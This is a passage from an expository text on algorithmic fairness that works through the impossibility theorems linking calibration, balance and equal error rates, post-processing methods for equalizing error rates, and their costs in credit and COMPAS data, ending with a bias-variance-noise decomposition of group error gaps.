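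[p_A/(1 − p_A)] × (1 − u) = [p_B/(1 − p_B)] × (1 − u)

Either the odds are equal, in which case the base rates are too, or u is 1. If u is 1, the equation makes v zero. Scores range from 0 to 1, so everyone with the outcome must have scored exactly 1 and everyone without it exactly 0. A procedure that cannot distinguish between two people with the same record can achieve this only if each record determines the outcome.

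Perfect prediction satisfies every condition. With equal base rates, an office can also satisfy them by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but that score is useless for telling people apart. A more informative score that meets the conditions may not exist, even when base rates are equal. Suppose a group C has 100 members, all with a true risk of 0.5, so that its base rate is the same as A's. Calibration forces a score of 0.5 on everyone in C, so the average score among its members with the outcome is 0.5, against 0.68 in A. The office can bring A's average down to 0.5 only by giving everyone in A the same score, which discards all it knows about how they differ. Kleinberg and colleagues show more generally that an informative score can meet all the conditions only if one informative calibrated score favours the first group or neither, and another favours the second group or neither.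 If people with the same record must always get the same score, deciding whether an informative score can meet the conditions is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every large case.

### Why more training data does not help

The theorem assumes that the true risk of every record is already known, so estimating the risks from more data cannot get round it.

A short calculation shows where the imbalance comes from. Among people with a calibrated score of s, a share 1 − s lack the outcome, and each of them carries a score of s. Averaged over everyone with that score, this contributes s(1 − s) to the scores of people without the outcome. A share s have the outcome, and each of them falls short of a perfect score by 1 − s, which contributes s(1 − s) again. This is also the expected squared error at that score. So if L is the Brier score of a calibrated score in a group,

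v = L/(1 − p) and 1 − u = L/p

Groups A and B both have an L of 0.16. In A, half the people have the outcome, so dividing L by the share without it and by the share with it gives 0.32 in both cases. In B, those shares are 0.68 and 0.32, so the averages are 0.24 and 0.50. The total error is the same, but in B it is divided among fewer people with the outcome and more people without it. Even if L differs between the groups, both averages can match only if the base rates are equal or L is zero in both groups.

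More training data brings a score closer to the true risks and so lowers L, but only down to the irreducible loss, E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]. The scores for groups A and B already have this minimum loss. Recording more information about each person could lower L further, because uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the information recorded. The conflict therefore has two causes, unequal base rates and irreducible uncertainty, and more training data changes neither.

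McNamara (2019) observes in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* that predictions are bound to be imperfect whenever the recorded features and the group do not determine the outcome, as is typical when predicting what people will do. McNamara trained an ordinary logistic regression on the Broward County data, using age, gender, race and criminal history. Its average predicted risk was close to the actual rate of reoffending for African-Americans (55 against 54 per cent) and for everyone else (41 against 40 per cent). But among people who did not reoffend, the average predicted risk was 48 per cent for African-Americans and 36 per cent for everyone else. McNamara's model, which had no connection to Northpointe, therefore showed the same pattern that ProPublica had reported.

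### When the conditions hold only roughly

No real score meets these conditions exactly, so Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Allow each condition to fail by a proportion of up to ε. Then either the two base rates lie within f(ε) of each other, or the average score among people with the outcome is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

As ε shrinks to zero, so does f(ε). A score can therefore come very close to satisfying all the conditions only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or prediction is nearly perfect. This means the impossibility result does not depend on requiring exact equality.

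The bound is weak at realistic tolerances, though. A tolerance of 1 per cent gives f = 0.105, and a tolerance of 10 per cent gives f = 0.54, which allows base rates 54 percentage points apart with no requirement on accuracy. The base rates of A and B differ by 18 points, so they count as approximately equal once the tolerance exceeds about 2 per cent, and the theorem then implies nothing more about the two groups. Yet their average scores among people with the outcome, 0.68 and 0.50, differ by far more than 2 per cent.

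So an office cannot use the approximate theorem to work out how large a gap must remain, how much of it must fall on people with the outcome, or how much accuracy it would lose by shrinking the gap. Smola and Smola prove a tighter bound, proportional to the tolerances rather than their square root, and other later work gives an exact equation for how much unfairness must remain.

### Scores and decisions compared

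People often cite the two theorems as one result, but neither contains the other.

| | Chouldechova | Kleinberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Decisions at one threshold | Scores |
| Same meaning in both groups | Equal positive predictive values | Calibration within groups |
| Equal mistakes | Equal false positive and false negative rates | Equal average scores among people with the same outcome |
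| Exceptions | Equal base rates, no false positives, or no true positives | Equal base rates or perfect prediction |

Kleinberg and colleagues cover decisions as a special case by treating "flagged" and "not flagged" as the only two scores. Calibration then requires the outcome to be equally common in both groups among flagged people, and also among unflagged people. This condition is stricter than Chouldechova's, and it rules out the exceptional cases with no false positives or no true positives.

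With more than two scores, a gap opens between the theorems. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022), a blog post, fills it with an example of two groups of 50 people. In one group 40 people have the outcome, and in the other 10 do. A classifier flags all of the people with the outcome and a fifth of the people without it, so the error rates are identical:

| | High base rate | Low base rate |
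|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Flagged | 42 | 18 |
| False positive rate | 2 of 10 = 20% | 8 of 40 = 20% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 0% |
| Calibrated score of flagged people | 40/42 = 0.95 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| Calibrated score of everyone else | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the scores are perfectly calibrated, the prediction is imperfect, and the base rates are far apart, yet a single threshold of 0.5 gives the two groups equal error rates. This is consistent with both theorems. The average scores among people with the outcome are 0.95 in one group and 0.56 in the other, so balance fails, as the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues implies. The positive predictive values are also 0.95 and 0.56, so predictive parity fails, as Chouldechova's theorem implies.

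*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), by Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar, turns this into a general strategy. A single output cannot normally satisfy both calibration and equal error rates, but an algorithm produces two outputs, a score and a decision. One can ask for a calibrated score and a decision with equal error rates. Many people want this combination, so the usual claim that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible is too strong.

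The example still depends on luck. Moving the threshold produces a curve of possible error rates for each group, and the two curves have to meet at the chosen point. The blog post argues that they will seldom do so on their own, and that an office could make them meet only by predicting less accurately for the group it now predicts better. Chouldechova's identity also implies that, when the error rates are equal, a flagged person from the first group is more likely to have the predicted outcome than a flagged person from the second. A judge who saw only the flag would therefore have reason to treat the person from the first group more severely.

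### Demographic parity and weaker demands

Some people want an office to flag the same share of each group, whatever the base rates. This is called demographic parity, or statistical parity. For scores, it requires at least that the groups have the same average score. Calibrated scores can't meet this requirement when base rates differ, because each group's average score equals its base rate. Even perfect prediction would violate demographic parity, since an office that flags exactly the people who have the outcome flags 50 per cent of A and 32 per cent of B.

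Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates. The share of a group that the office flags is

FPR + p × (1 − FNR − FPR)

If both groups have the same error rates but different base rates, the algorithm can flag the same share of each group only if 1 − FNR equals FPR. People with the outcome are then no more likely to be flagged than people without it. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also concludes that statistical parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the selection is no better than random.

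In McNamara's reading of the formula, when error rates are equal, the gap between the shares flagged is the gap in base rates multiplied by 1 − FNR − FPR. If the office flagged 80 per cent of people with the outcome and 20 per cent of those without it in both A and B, the 18-point gap in base rates would become a 10.8-point gap in flags. Equal error rates always shrink the difference between groups when prediction is imperfect but better than chance. With a calibrated score, the groups' average scores differ by the full 18 points. A score cannot both preserve the difference and shrink it, which is perhaps the most intuitive way to see the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

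Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, adds a measure that Thorndike proposed in 1971, the number of people flagged divided by the number who have the outcome. Miconi proves that this ratio, the error rates and the predictive values (the outcome rates among flagged and unflagged people) conflict when base rates differ between groups and yes-or-no predictions make both kinds of mistake. If an office equalizes both error rates across groups, the ratio and the predictive values must differ, and if it equalizes the predictive values instead, the ratio and the error rates must differ.

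Single measures from different families can still be equal for both groups. The algebra allows an office to give B the same false negative rate, positive predictive value and Thorndike ratio as A if it accepts a lower false positive rate for B, which is 9.4 per cent in the case worked out above. The office cannot do this with the records it has, because it would have to flag 32 members of B and be right in 80 per cent of those cases, and only 20 members have a true risk of 0.8.

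Another line of research weakens calibration, on the grounds that requiring accurate scores may have little to do with equal treatment. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) examines a much weaker condition called base rate tracking. It allows scores to be too high or too low on average, as long as the average error is the same in every group. For example, if everyone in a group with a base rate of 2/3 scores 5/6, and everyone in a group with a base rate of 1/3 scores 1/2, then both groups score 1/6 too high. The condition holds, although neither group's scores are calibrated.

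The conflict survives. A group's average score minus its base rate equals

v − p × (v + 1 − u)

If u and v are the same in both groups, the difference between average score and base rate can also be the same only if the base rates are equal or v + 1 − u is zero, which again means perfect prediction. Stewart and colleagues obtain the same result for the ratio of average score to base rate. Balance therefore conflicts even with a much weaker requirement than calibration, that differences in average scores should follow differences in base rates.

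Weakening calibration far enough avoids the impossibility. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) require only that each group's base rate lie between the group's lowest and highest scores. They call this condition spanning and show that it is compatible with equal error rates. But spanning rules out very little. If a flag counts as a score of 1 and no flag as a score of 0, any rule that flags some but not all members of each group satisfies it. Nielsen and Stewart accept that the condition is weak and do not offer it as sufficient for fairness.

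### Can a longer checklist certify fairness?

These results all concern criteria that cannot hold together. In May 2026, Smola and Smola proved that no finite list of criteria is enough to show that a model is fair, even if the model satisfies every one. They named this the Pokémon theorem, after the game in which players try to catch every creature.

In their basic setting, a criterion compares the average of some quantity in the two groups, such as age, income or the share of people flagged. Suppose an auditor checks only average age. Everyone in one group is 40, while half of the other group is 30 and half is 50. The groups pass, although they differ. The auditor can catch this case by also checking the spread of ages, but other groups will have the same average and spread and still differ in some other way.

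In the proof, Smola and Smola represent each group's data as a vector, chosen so that two groups have the same vector only if their data have identical distributions. Each criterion is a direction in the same space, and the groups satisfy it when the difference between their vectors has no component in that direction. A list of m criteria spans at most m dimensions. If the groups differ but satisfy every criterion on the list, the difference between their vectors is perpendicular to all of those directions, and the groups will fail a new criterion that points along that difference.

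Smola and Smola define fairness as the recorded data having the same distribution in both groups. Any procedure that ignores group membership would then treat the groups identically by every measure that compares their data. But this definition describes the population, not the score or the office. Two groups with equal base rates and equal error rates would fail it if their files recorded different average heights, even if the score ignored height. Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether such a difference matters depends on the application. If fairness instead means calibration, or equal error rates at the threshold actually used, the groups' data need not have the same distribution, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt a finding that the model passes that test.

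It matters more for an auditor who wants equal error rates at every threshold. When a score can take infinitely many values, groups that match at any finite number of thresholds may still differ at another. Even this limit is theoretical. If a record can take only d different values, d − 1 well-chosen criteria are enough to certify that the data are identical, although d is enormous for most administrative files. In experiments, Smola and Smola found that the best short lists of criteria captured most of the difference between groups. By their measure, two criteria left only 10 per cent of the difference in the COMPAS data. The same result took 12 criteria for men and women in a standard income dataset, and 30 for white and non-white respondents in a Californian survey.

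### Common misreadings

The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues show that particular statistical conditions cannot hold together, though each can hold without the others. The most common summary, "fairness is impossible", is wrong because fairness, as Chouldechova stresses, is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives a better summary: "you can't have it all". Kleinberg and colleagues left open whether a calibrated score can also satisfy a single error-rate condition, and Pleiss and colleagues soon showed that it can. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* notes the drawback that this essentially requires randomizing some of the predictions.

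The vocabulary causes further mistakes. Nielsen and Stewart identify three conditions called "equalized odds": the same average scores, the same error rates at a given threshold, and the same full distribution of scores, in each case among people with the same outcome. Authors sometimes attach a theorem to the wrong condition. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), for example, credits Kleinberg and colleagues with a theorem about predictive parity, a theorem closer to Chouldechova's. "Separation" is even more confusing, because many computer scientists use it for equal error rates, while in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* it means perfect prediction, one of the exceptions to the theorem.

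Kleinberg and colleagues and Miconi both emphasize that the theorems apply to judges, doctors and committees as well as to algorithms, because the proofs use only the scores or decisions and what happened afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease whose carriers are more often women than men. Any test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must do at least one of three things: misstate the risk for at least one sex, give non-carriers of one sex higher average scores than non-carriers of the other, or give carriers of one sex higher average scores than carriers of the other. A physician who estimated the risk without the test would face the same choice, and it would be harder to see which option the physician had taken.

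The impossibility result holds whether or not the algorithm can use group membership. In the setup of Kleinberg and colleagues, the score depends only on a person's record and not directly on their group, but the proof also covers records that reveal the group completely.

It is also a mistake to treat every gap in error rates as mathematically necessary. Miconi warns against using the theorems to excuse obvious injustices. Some imbalance must exist when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but a score built carelessly or with prejudice will also produce imbalance, often more of it. The theorems also apply equally to accurate base rates and to those distorted by biased arrests.

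## Adjusting a score to equalize error rates, from 2016

When an office cannot meet every condition, it can choose which ones to meet. Since 2016, researchers have published several post-processing methods for meeting the chosen conditions, and an office can apply them even to a score it buys from a company.

### The curve of attainable error rates

Hardt and colleagues start by plotting a group's error rates, with one point for each score threshold. The horizontal axis shows the false positive rate, and the vertical axis shows the share of people with the outcome whom the office flags, which is 1 minus the false negative rate. The points form the group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve.

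Groups A and B have only two scores, so thresholds give each group three points. A threshold above 0.8 flags nobody, at (0, 0), and a threshold below 0.2 flags everybody, at (1, 1). A threshold of 0.5 gives (0.20, 0.80) in A and (0.059, 0.50) in B. The groups have equal error rates when they are at the same point, so with thresholds alone, the office can equalize error rates only by flagging nobody or everybody.

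The office can reach more points by making some decisions at random. Suppose it chooses half of A's members by lot, applies the threshold of 0.5 to them and flags none of the others. A's error rates are then halfway between (0.20, 0.80) and (0, 0). By changing the odds of the draw, the office can reach any point on the lines joining the three original points, or between those lines and the diagonal, where a flag is no better than chance.

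Both groups can reach only the points that their two regions share. At any false positive rate, the best they can do together is the lower of the two curves. The relevant parts of the curves are:

- Group A: share of people with the outcome flagged = 4 × false positive rate
- Group B: share of people with the outcome flagged = 0.469 + 0.531 × false positive rate

These lines cross at a false positive rate of about 13.5 per cent, where the office flags 54 per cent of the people with the outcome and misses 46 per cent. To reach this point in A, the office must leave about a third of the 50 high scorers unflagged, chosen at random. In B, it must flag all 20 high scorers and about 8 per cent of the 80 low scorers, also chosen at random.

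| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 13.5% | 5.9% | 13.5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 46% | 50% | 46% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong decisions per 100 people | 20 | 30 | 20 | 24 |

Overall, the share of wrong decisions rises from 20 to about 27 per cent. The adjustment equalizes the error rates mostly by making each group's better rate worse. The office now makes more than twice as many false negatives in A as before, and more than twice as many false positives in B. A's false positive rate falls by 6.5 percentage points, and B's false negative rate by only 4.

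The crossing point is the best choice if the office thinks a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If it thought a miss was three times as bad, the best way to equalize the error rates would be to flag all 200 people. Even with that view of misses, it would not flag anyone with a score of 0.2 if it didn't have to equalize the rates.

Hardt and colleagues also consider equalizing only the error rate among people with the outcome, which they call equal opportunity. In the example, the office would leave B as it was and spare three-eighths of A's high scorers. It would then miss half of the people with the outcome in each group, and wrong decisions would rise to 25.6 per cent. When scores vary smoothly, a different threshold for each group can meet this weaker condition without random decisions.

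Using the same records more cleverly would not reduce these losses. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score equals the true risk given the record and the group, the best rule with equal error rates can be built from the score and the group alone. If the score is only close to the true risk, the resulting rule is nearly the best.

After the adjustment, a flag is right 80 per cent of the time in A and 65 per cent in B, so predictive parity fails, as Chouldechova's identity requires. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) equalizes error rates with the same kind of random adjustment, then removes the remaining conflict by changing the stakes of being flagged. The argument depends on people changing their behaviour in response to the stakes, so it does not help an office predicting something people do not choose, such as a disease.

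### What equal error rates cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of each condition using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. In their exercise, a lender makes money on applicants whose chance of not defaulting is above 82 per cent. The lender's profit is highest when it sets the best threshold separately for each of four racial groups, with no fairness condition. The other rules earned the following shares of that maximum:

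| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity: same share of non-defaulters approved in each group | 92.8% |
| Equal error rates | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity: same share of applicants approved in each group | 69.8% |

Equal error rates cost the lender much more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best among white applicants. The lender can still use that extra accuracy under equal opportunity, but equal error rates require it to judge every group only as accurately as the group for which the scores work worst. It also lends more cautiously under equal error rates, so people in every group who would have repaid find it slightly harder to get a loan.

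The profits are illustrative because the calculation treated a default on any account within about two years as a default on the loan. An 18 per cent risk of default on any account corresponded to a risk of only about 2 per cent on a new loan.

Hardt and colleagues advise an office to invest first in better features and more data, and to adjust the decisions only when that is no longer an option. They also do not treat unequal error rates as proof of unfairness. They construct two situations in which group, score and outcome have the same statistical relationship. In one, the score combines the applicant's group with a relevant feature such as a driving record. In the other, the score is income, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. The first looks like profiling and the second does not, but no test that uses only group, score and outcome can distinguish them. The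 same adjustment equalizes the error rates in both.

### Unequal treatment at the same risk

In the example, the office now treats people with the same true risk differently. A person with a risk of 0.8 is certain to be flagged in B but has about a 68 per cent chance of being flagged in A. At 0.2, the chance is 8 per cent in B and zero in A. The error rates match because members of B are more likely to be flagged at each level of risk.

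*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that members of one group may have no access to the odds offered to another. It also criticizes how the method treats people within a group. With a continuous score, the office uses two thresholds per group. It flags everyone above the upper one and flags people between the two at random, all with the same probability, however accurately the score distinguishes among them. If the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.7, people with scores of 0.41 and 0.69 have the same chance of being flagged, while someone at 0.71 is certain to be flagged.

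The coin tosses also make the decisions hard to reproduce. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used program for this kind of adjustment, on data from courts, lenders, hospitals and schools. The program's results changed between otherwise identical runs until Narla fixed the seed of its random number generator. An office that reran the program without fixing the seed could reach a different decision about the same person.

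Narla also found that the adjustment was more reliable when the initial gap between groups was large. It reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where the shares of people flagged had differed by more than 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where they had differed by less than 5 points. The five failures with large gaps disappeared when Narla either excluded very small groups or fitted the thresholds on data the model had not seen, which suggests that sampling noise and overfitting caused them. Narla sorted the cases by differences in the share flagged, so these results are only indirect evidence about equal error rates.

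### Keeping calibration and equalizing one error

A judge or doctor who reads the score may need it to stay calibrated. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) asked how much equality of error a calibrated score allows. They measured error by average scores, as balance does. The error is the average score among people without the outcome, and 1 minus the average score among people with it. An office may equalize either error between groups, or one weighted sum of the two. Pleiss and colleagues prove that a calibrated score cannot equalize two different weighted sums when base rates differ, unless prediction is perfect.

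Their method leaves the group with the higher error alone and makes the score less informative for the other. It picks a share α of that group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated, because the outcome occurs at the base rate in a random sample of the group. The share needed is

α = (target error − current error) / (error if everyone gets the base rate − current error)

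Suppose the office wants equal average scores among people with the outcome. The averages are 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B, so the errors are 0.32 and 0.50. The office cannot improve B's scores, which already equal the true risks, so it has to raise A's error to 0.50. If everyone in A received the base rate of 0.5, the error would be exactly 0.50. Therefore

α = (0.50 − 0.32) / (0.50 − 0.32) = 1

The office has to give everyone in A the blanket score of 0.5, which raises A's Brier score from 0.16 to 0.25.

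If the base rates were closer, the office would need to replace fewer of A's scores. If B had 40 members at 0.8 instead of 20, the office would need to replace only about a quarter of them. If B had only 10 members at 0.8, B's error would be about 0.62, more than the largest error a calibrated score can have in A, so the office could not equalize the averages.

Equal average scores also do not guarantee equal decisions. Everyone in A scores 0.5, so if the office flags only people who score above 0.5, it misses all 50 people in A with the outcome, compared with half of those in B.

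Pleiss and colleagues tested the method on three datasets:

- **Income.** They equalized the error for men and women who earned more than $50,000. The method worked, but it widened the gap in the other error and made the predictions less accurate overall.
- **Heart disease.** They compared middle-aged and older adults, counting a missed condition as three times as bad as a false alarm. The weighted errors were almost equal to begin with, so little had to change. The two groups could still face different kinds of mistake.
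- **COMPAS.** They tried to equalize the average scores of Black and white defendants who did not reoffend, and found it impossible.

McNamara's figures for Broward County show why COMPAS failed. A calibrated score's average among people who did not reoffend cannot exceed their group's reoffending rate. For defendants who were not African-American, that rate was about 40 per cent, so the average could not reach the 48 per cent that McNamara's model gave African-Americans who did not reoffend.

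Pleiss and colleagues prove that, if nobody can improve the score for the worse-off group, no other calibrated solution has lower error than this method. They still find the method unsatisfactory because it helps nobody in the worse-off group and withholds information about randomly chosen people in the other group. They advise offices to choose either calibration or equal error rates rather than a weakened version of both, and to look for better data on the group with the higher error.

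*Where to Intervene?* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. It tested fairness methods on models trained with artificial data, generated to protect the privacy of the people in the original records. The adjustment for equal error rates gave consistent results, but the calibrated version gave the most variable results of the methods applied after training.

### The case for a single threshold

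Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, put the cost-benefit argument for a single threshold into a formula. Suppose a court detains defendants to prevent violent crime. Let c be the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. The expected net benefit of detaining someone with true risk p(x) is

p(x) − c

This is positive exactly when the risk is above c, so the total benefit is greatest when the court detains everyone above c and nobody below it.

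With c = 0.5, the original rule for groups A and B has a net benefit of 21, because it flags 70 people with a score of 0.8 and each contributes 0.3. Adjusting the rule to equalize error rates reduces the net benefit to about 14, because the office no longer flags 16 people in A who were worth flagging, and it now flags 6 or 7 people in B for whom a flag does more harm than good.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that, if a court requires equal false positive rates, the best rule uses a separate threshold for each group. They estimated the loss from this requirement using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County. They trained their own model to predict arrests for violent crime without using race, and it ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. They then compared rules that each detained 30 per cent of defendants.

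| Condition added | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Same share detained in each racial group | 17% | 9% |
| Same false positive rate | 14% | 7% |
| Same share detained among defendants with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also has drawbacks. It detained 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among those not arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of white defendants. The gap that ProPublica criticized therefore appears even under a rule chosen only to prevent as much violent crime as possible.

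The 7 per cent is a relative increase, so it does not show how many additional crimes would occur. It also depends on the court detaining exactly 30 per cent of defendants under either rule, and on arrests being a fair measure of violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think policing distorts arrests for violent crime less than arrests for minor offences. Their calculation treats every detention as equally harmful, though they acknowledge that detaining a child's only carer does more harm than detaining someone without children. If a community gave extra weight to harm in heavily policed neighbourhoods, it would not accept the same c for everyone, and the argument for a single threshold would fail.

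A single threshold also does not protect against redlining, so Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend inspecting the algorithm as well as its decisions. They expect American courts to scrutinize separate thresholds closely, and they suggest other ways to reduce wrongful detention: collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with community supervision so that mistakes do less harm.

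### Moving between the criteria

A law or policy may require an office to give some weight to several goals, although Pleiss and colleagues advised choosing one. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) offers a method for combining them, called FAIM (Fair Interpolation Method). The office divides a total weight of 1 among calibration, balance among people without the outcome, and balance among people with it.

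FAIM first computes three new sets of scores for each group, one for each condition. For calibration, it replaces each score with the share of group members with that score who had the outcome. For balance, it moves the two groups' scores for people with the same outcome towards a common distribution between them.

The method then combines the three sets using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total change, measured here by squaring the change in each score. When each person has a single score, this keeps everyone in the group in the same order. The new score at each rank is the weighted average of the three scores at that rank.

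For small loans, Zehlike and colleagues suggest weights of 0.5 for calibration, 0.35 for balance among people who would repay and 0.15 for balance among people who would default. If the three sets had scores of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.50 at a borrower's rank, the new score would be

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.515

Unlike the methods of Hardt and Pleiss, FAIM does not use randomness, and it never moves a person below someone in the same group who had a lower score. But the 0.515 is no longer an estimate of the chance of default. A bank cannot use the new score to calculate expected losses unless all the weight is on calibration.

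FAIM worked less well in tests than in theory. Zehlike and colleagues simulated 100,000 loan applicants with a score that overrated one group and underrated the other. At first, 87 per cent of the unqualified applicants in the overrated group got loans, and almost none in the underrated group did. Putting all the weight on balance among unqualified applicants should have made these rates equal, but they were still 39 and 2 per cent. This is probably because FAIM calculates the adjustment from people whose outcomes are known, but applies it to new applicants by score alone, without knowing who is qualified. Accuracy rose from 85 to about 88 per cent, but the original score was deliberately bad, so this is little guide to how much accuracy a compromise would lose.

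On the COMPAS data, only defendants with a score of 5, at the threshold, changed category. Zehlike and colleagues concluded that the tool was so inaccurate that abandoning it would be better.

They also applied FAIM to 62,461 products on Zalando, an online clothing shop, and measured how often the ranking missed items that customers wanted. At first it missed 99 per cent of such items from little-known brands and 76 per cent from well-known ones. Calibration reduced these rates to 81 and 40 per cent but widened the gap between them from 23 to 41 points. Giving the three conditions equal weight narrowed the gap to 17 points, with rates of 88 and 71 per cent, both higher than under calibration alone. The compromise is therefore preferable only to someone who would accept more misses for both groups in order to reduce the gap.

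FAIM treats scores as continuous, so it does not suit a tool with only three or four possible scores. Zehlike and colleagues also could not rule out that a mixture of weights might make all three conditions worse, though they did not see this in their tests.

### Predictive parity from calibrated scores

An office may care most that the outcome is equally common among flagged people in every group. Calibrated scores do not guarantee this when there are more than two possible scores. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, found the most accurate rule that does. They also require the outcome to be equally common across groups among unflagged people, which is slightly more than predictive parity as defined so far.

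Groups A and B already meet both conditions, at 80 and 20 per cent. Suppose another group, D, has 40 members with a true risk of 0.9, 20 with a risk of 0.5 and 40 with a risk of 0.1. No single threshold gives D the same percentages as A.

| | A, threshold 0.5 | D, threshold 0.5 | D, threshold 0.4 | D, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Outcome among flagged | 80% | 90% | 77% | 80% |
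| Outcome among unflagged | 20% | 23% | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions | 20 | 18 | 18 | 20 |

Benger and Ligett find the adjusted rule by first working out which pairs of percentages each group can reach. For a given number of flags, the most accurate method is to flag people from the highest score down, drawing lots at the last score if it has more people than remaining flags. In D, 50 flags would go to everyone at 0.9 and half the people at 0.5, giving 82 per cent among flagged people and 18 per cent among unflagged people. The office can reach any less accurate pair with the same number of flags by assigning some of them at random. Benger and Ligett's algorithm then searches the pairs that all the groups can reach for the one with the lowest cost.

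The office cannot do better than 80 and 20 per cent for group A, because that group's scores are only 0.8 and 0.2. It therefore has to make slightly worse decisions about D, by sparing about 3 per cent of the people at 0.9 and flagging about 3 per cent of those at 0.1. As with equal error rates, decisions about the other groups can be no more accurate than decisions about the group that is harder to predict.

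The loss of accuracy was small in real data. On census records from California, the algorithm correctly predicted whether a person had a high income 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 81.9 per cent without the condition. The percentages for men and women still differed slightly, by less than half a point on average, because estimated scores are never perfectly calibrated.

On American credit scores, accuracy fell from 88.2 to 86.8 per cent, but this average does not show who was made worse off. Without the condition, 91 per cent of the white applicants predicted to repay did so, compared with 79 per cent of the Black applicants. The adjusted rule raised the figure for Black applicants to 91 per cent by being stricter with them. Among Black applicants predicted to default, the share who would have repaid rose from 13 to 23 per cent. These percentages imply that the share of Black applicants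 approved fell by roughly 15 points.

Predictive parity can also widen the gap in error rates. For COMPAS, Benger and Ligett's most accurate rule flags every Black defendant with a score of 5 or more, while the nearest simple threshold for white defendants is 6. They assumed that a given score meant the same risk for both races. The result is more extreme with ProPublica's original counts, which show lower rearrest rates for white defendants. If the court kept the threshold of 5 for Black defendants and matched both percentages, it would flag only about 16 per cent of white defendants. The false positive rate would be about 10 per cent for white defendants and 45 per cent for Black defendants, a much larger gap than ProPublica reported.

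Among the rules that meet their conditions, Benger and Ligett can also pick the one whose error rates are closest to equal, often with little loss of accuracy. They cannot guarantee that a useful rule exists. Each additional group limits the pairs of percentages that all groups can reach, and with enough groups there may be no such pair.

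## Separating noise in the data from faults in the model, from 2018

Post-processing equalizes error rates mostly by making some decisions worse. An office may be able to avoid this if it first finds out why the error rates differ. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides the gap in error between two groups into three parts, each with its own remedy.

### Bias, variance and noise

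Imagine that the office trains its model many times, each time on a new random sample of past cases. The predictions for a given record will vary from one training run to the next. With squared error, a person's expected error is the sum of these parts:

| Part | Meaning | Remedy when it differs between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Irreducible uncertainty, p(x)(1 − p(x)) | Record more about each person |
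| Bias | Squared difference between the average prediction and the true risk | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | Average squared difference between one run's prediction and the average prediction | Collect more training data |

"Bias" is a statistical term here and does not imply prejudice. Suppose a person's true risk is 0.8, and half of the training runs predict 0.6 and the other half 0.8. The average prediction is 0.7, so the bias is 0.1² = 0.01. Each prediction is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance is also 0.01. The noise is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the total expected squared error is 0.18.

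Write N, B and V for a group's average noise, bias and variance. The gap in error between groups A and B is then

| (N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B) |

The parts can cancel out, so the gap can be small even when the model is poor for one group and the data are noisy for the other. The formula also works for yes-or-no decisions, including false positive and false negative rates. For these decisions, variance sometimes lowers the error, because when most training runs give the wrong decision about someone, a run that differs from the majority gives the right one.

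If the noise differs between groups, Chen and colleagues prove that closing the gap requires either adding information or making the model worse than the best possible one. Adjusting decisions at random, as Hardt and colleagues do, makes the model worse. Chen and colleagues think this makes sense only when the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more. They reject it altogether for clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

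In one experiment, they used 32,561 American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and its inputs did not include sex. It missed 38.8 per cent of the high-earning men and 44.8 per cent of the high-earning women. It wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1 per cent of the other men and 3.3 per cent of the other women.

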